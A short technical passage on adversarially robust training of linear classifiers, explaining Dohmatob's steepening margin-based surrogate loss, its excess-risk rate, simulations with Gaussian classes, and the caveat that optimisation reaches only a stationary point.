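For linear classifiers, training with a margin loss can attain the best rate. Dohmatob replaces the 0-1 loss under attack with a smooth, non-convex function of the margin and makes it steeper as the sample grows. The same proof works for the ρ-margin loss on scores with $\|w\|_*=1$. This loss differs from the 0-1 loss only when the adversarial margin lies between 0 and $\rho$. If the margins have a bounded density, this happens with probability of order $\rho$, so choosing $\rho=1/\sqrt n$ adds only order $1/\sqrt n$ to the excess risk. The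 learner's excess risk over the best linear classifier under attack is then of order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$. The robust margin bound is useless at such a small $\rho$ because it contains a factor $1/\rho$. The VC argument avoids this factor, but its bound depends on the dimension.

The steepness of the loss has to grow with the sample size. In simulations with two Gaussian classes in the plane, noisier in one direction, Dohmatob found that the risk under attack approached that of the best linear classifier when the loss became steeper, but not when its steepness was fixed. The theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the non-convex loss. Dohmatob's algorithm guarantees only a stationary point, although in the experiments that point was also the global minimum.
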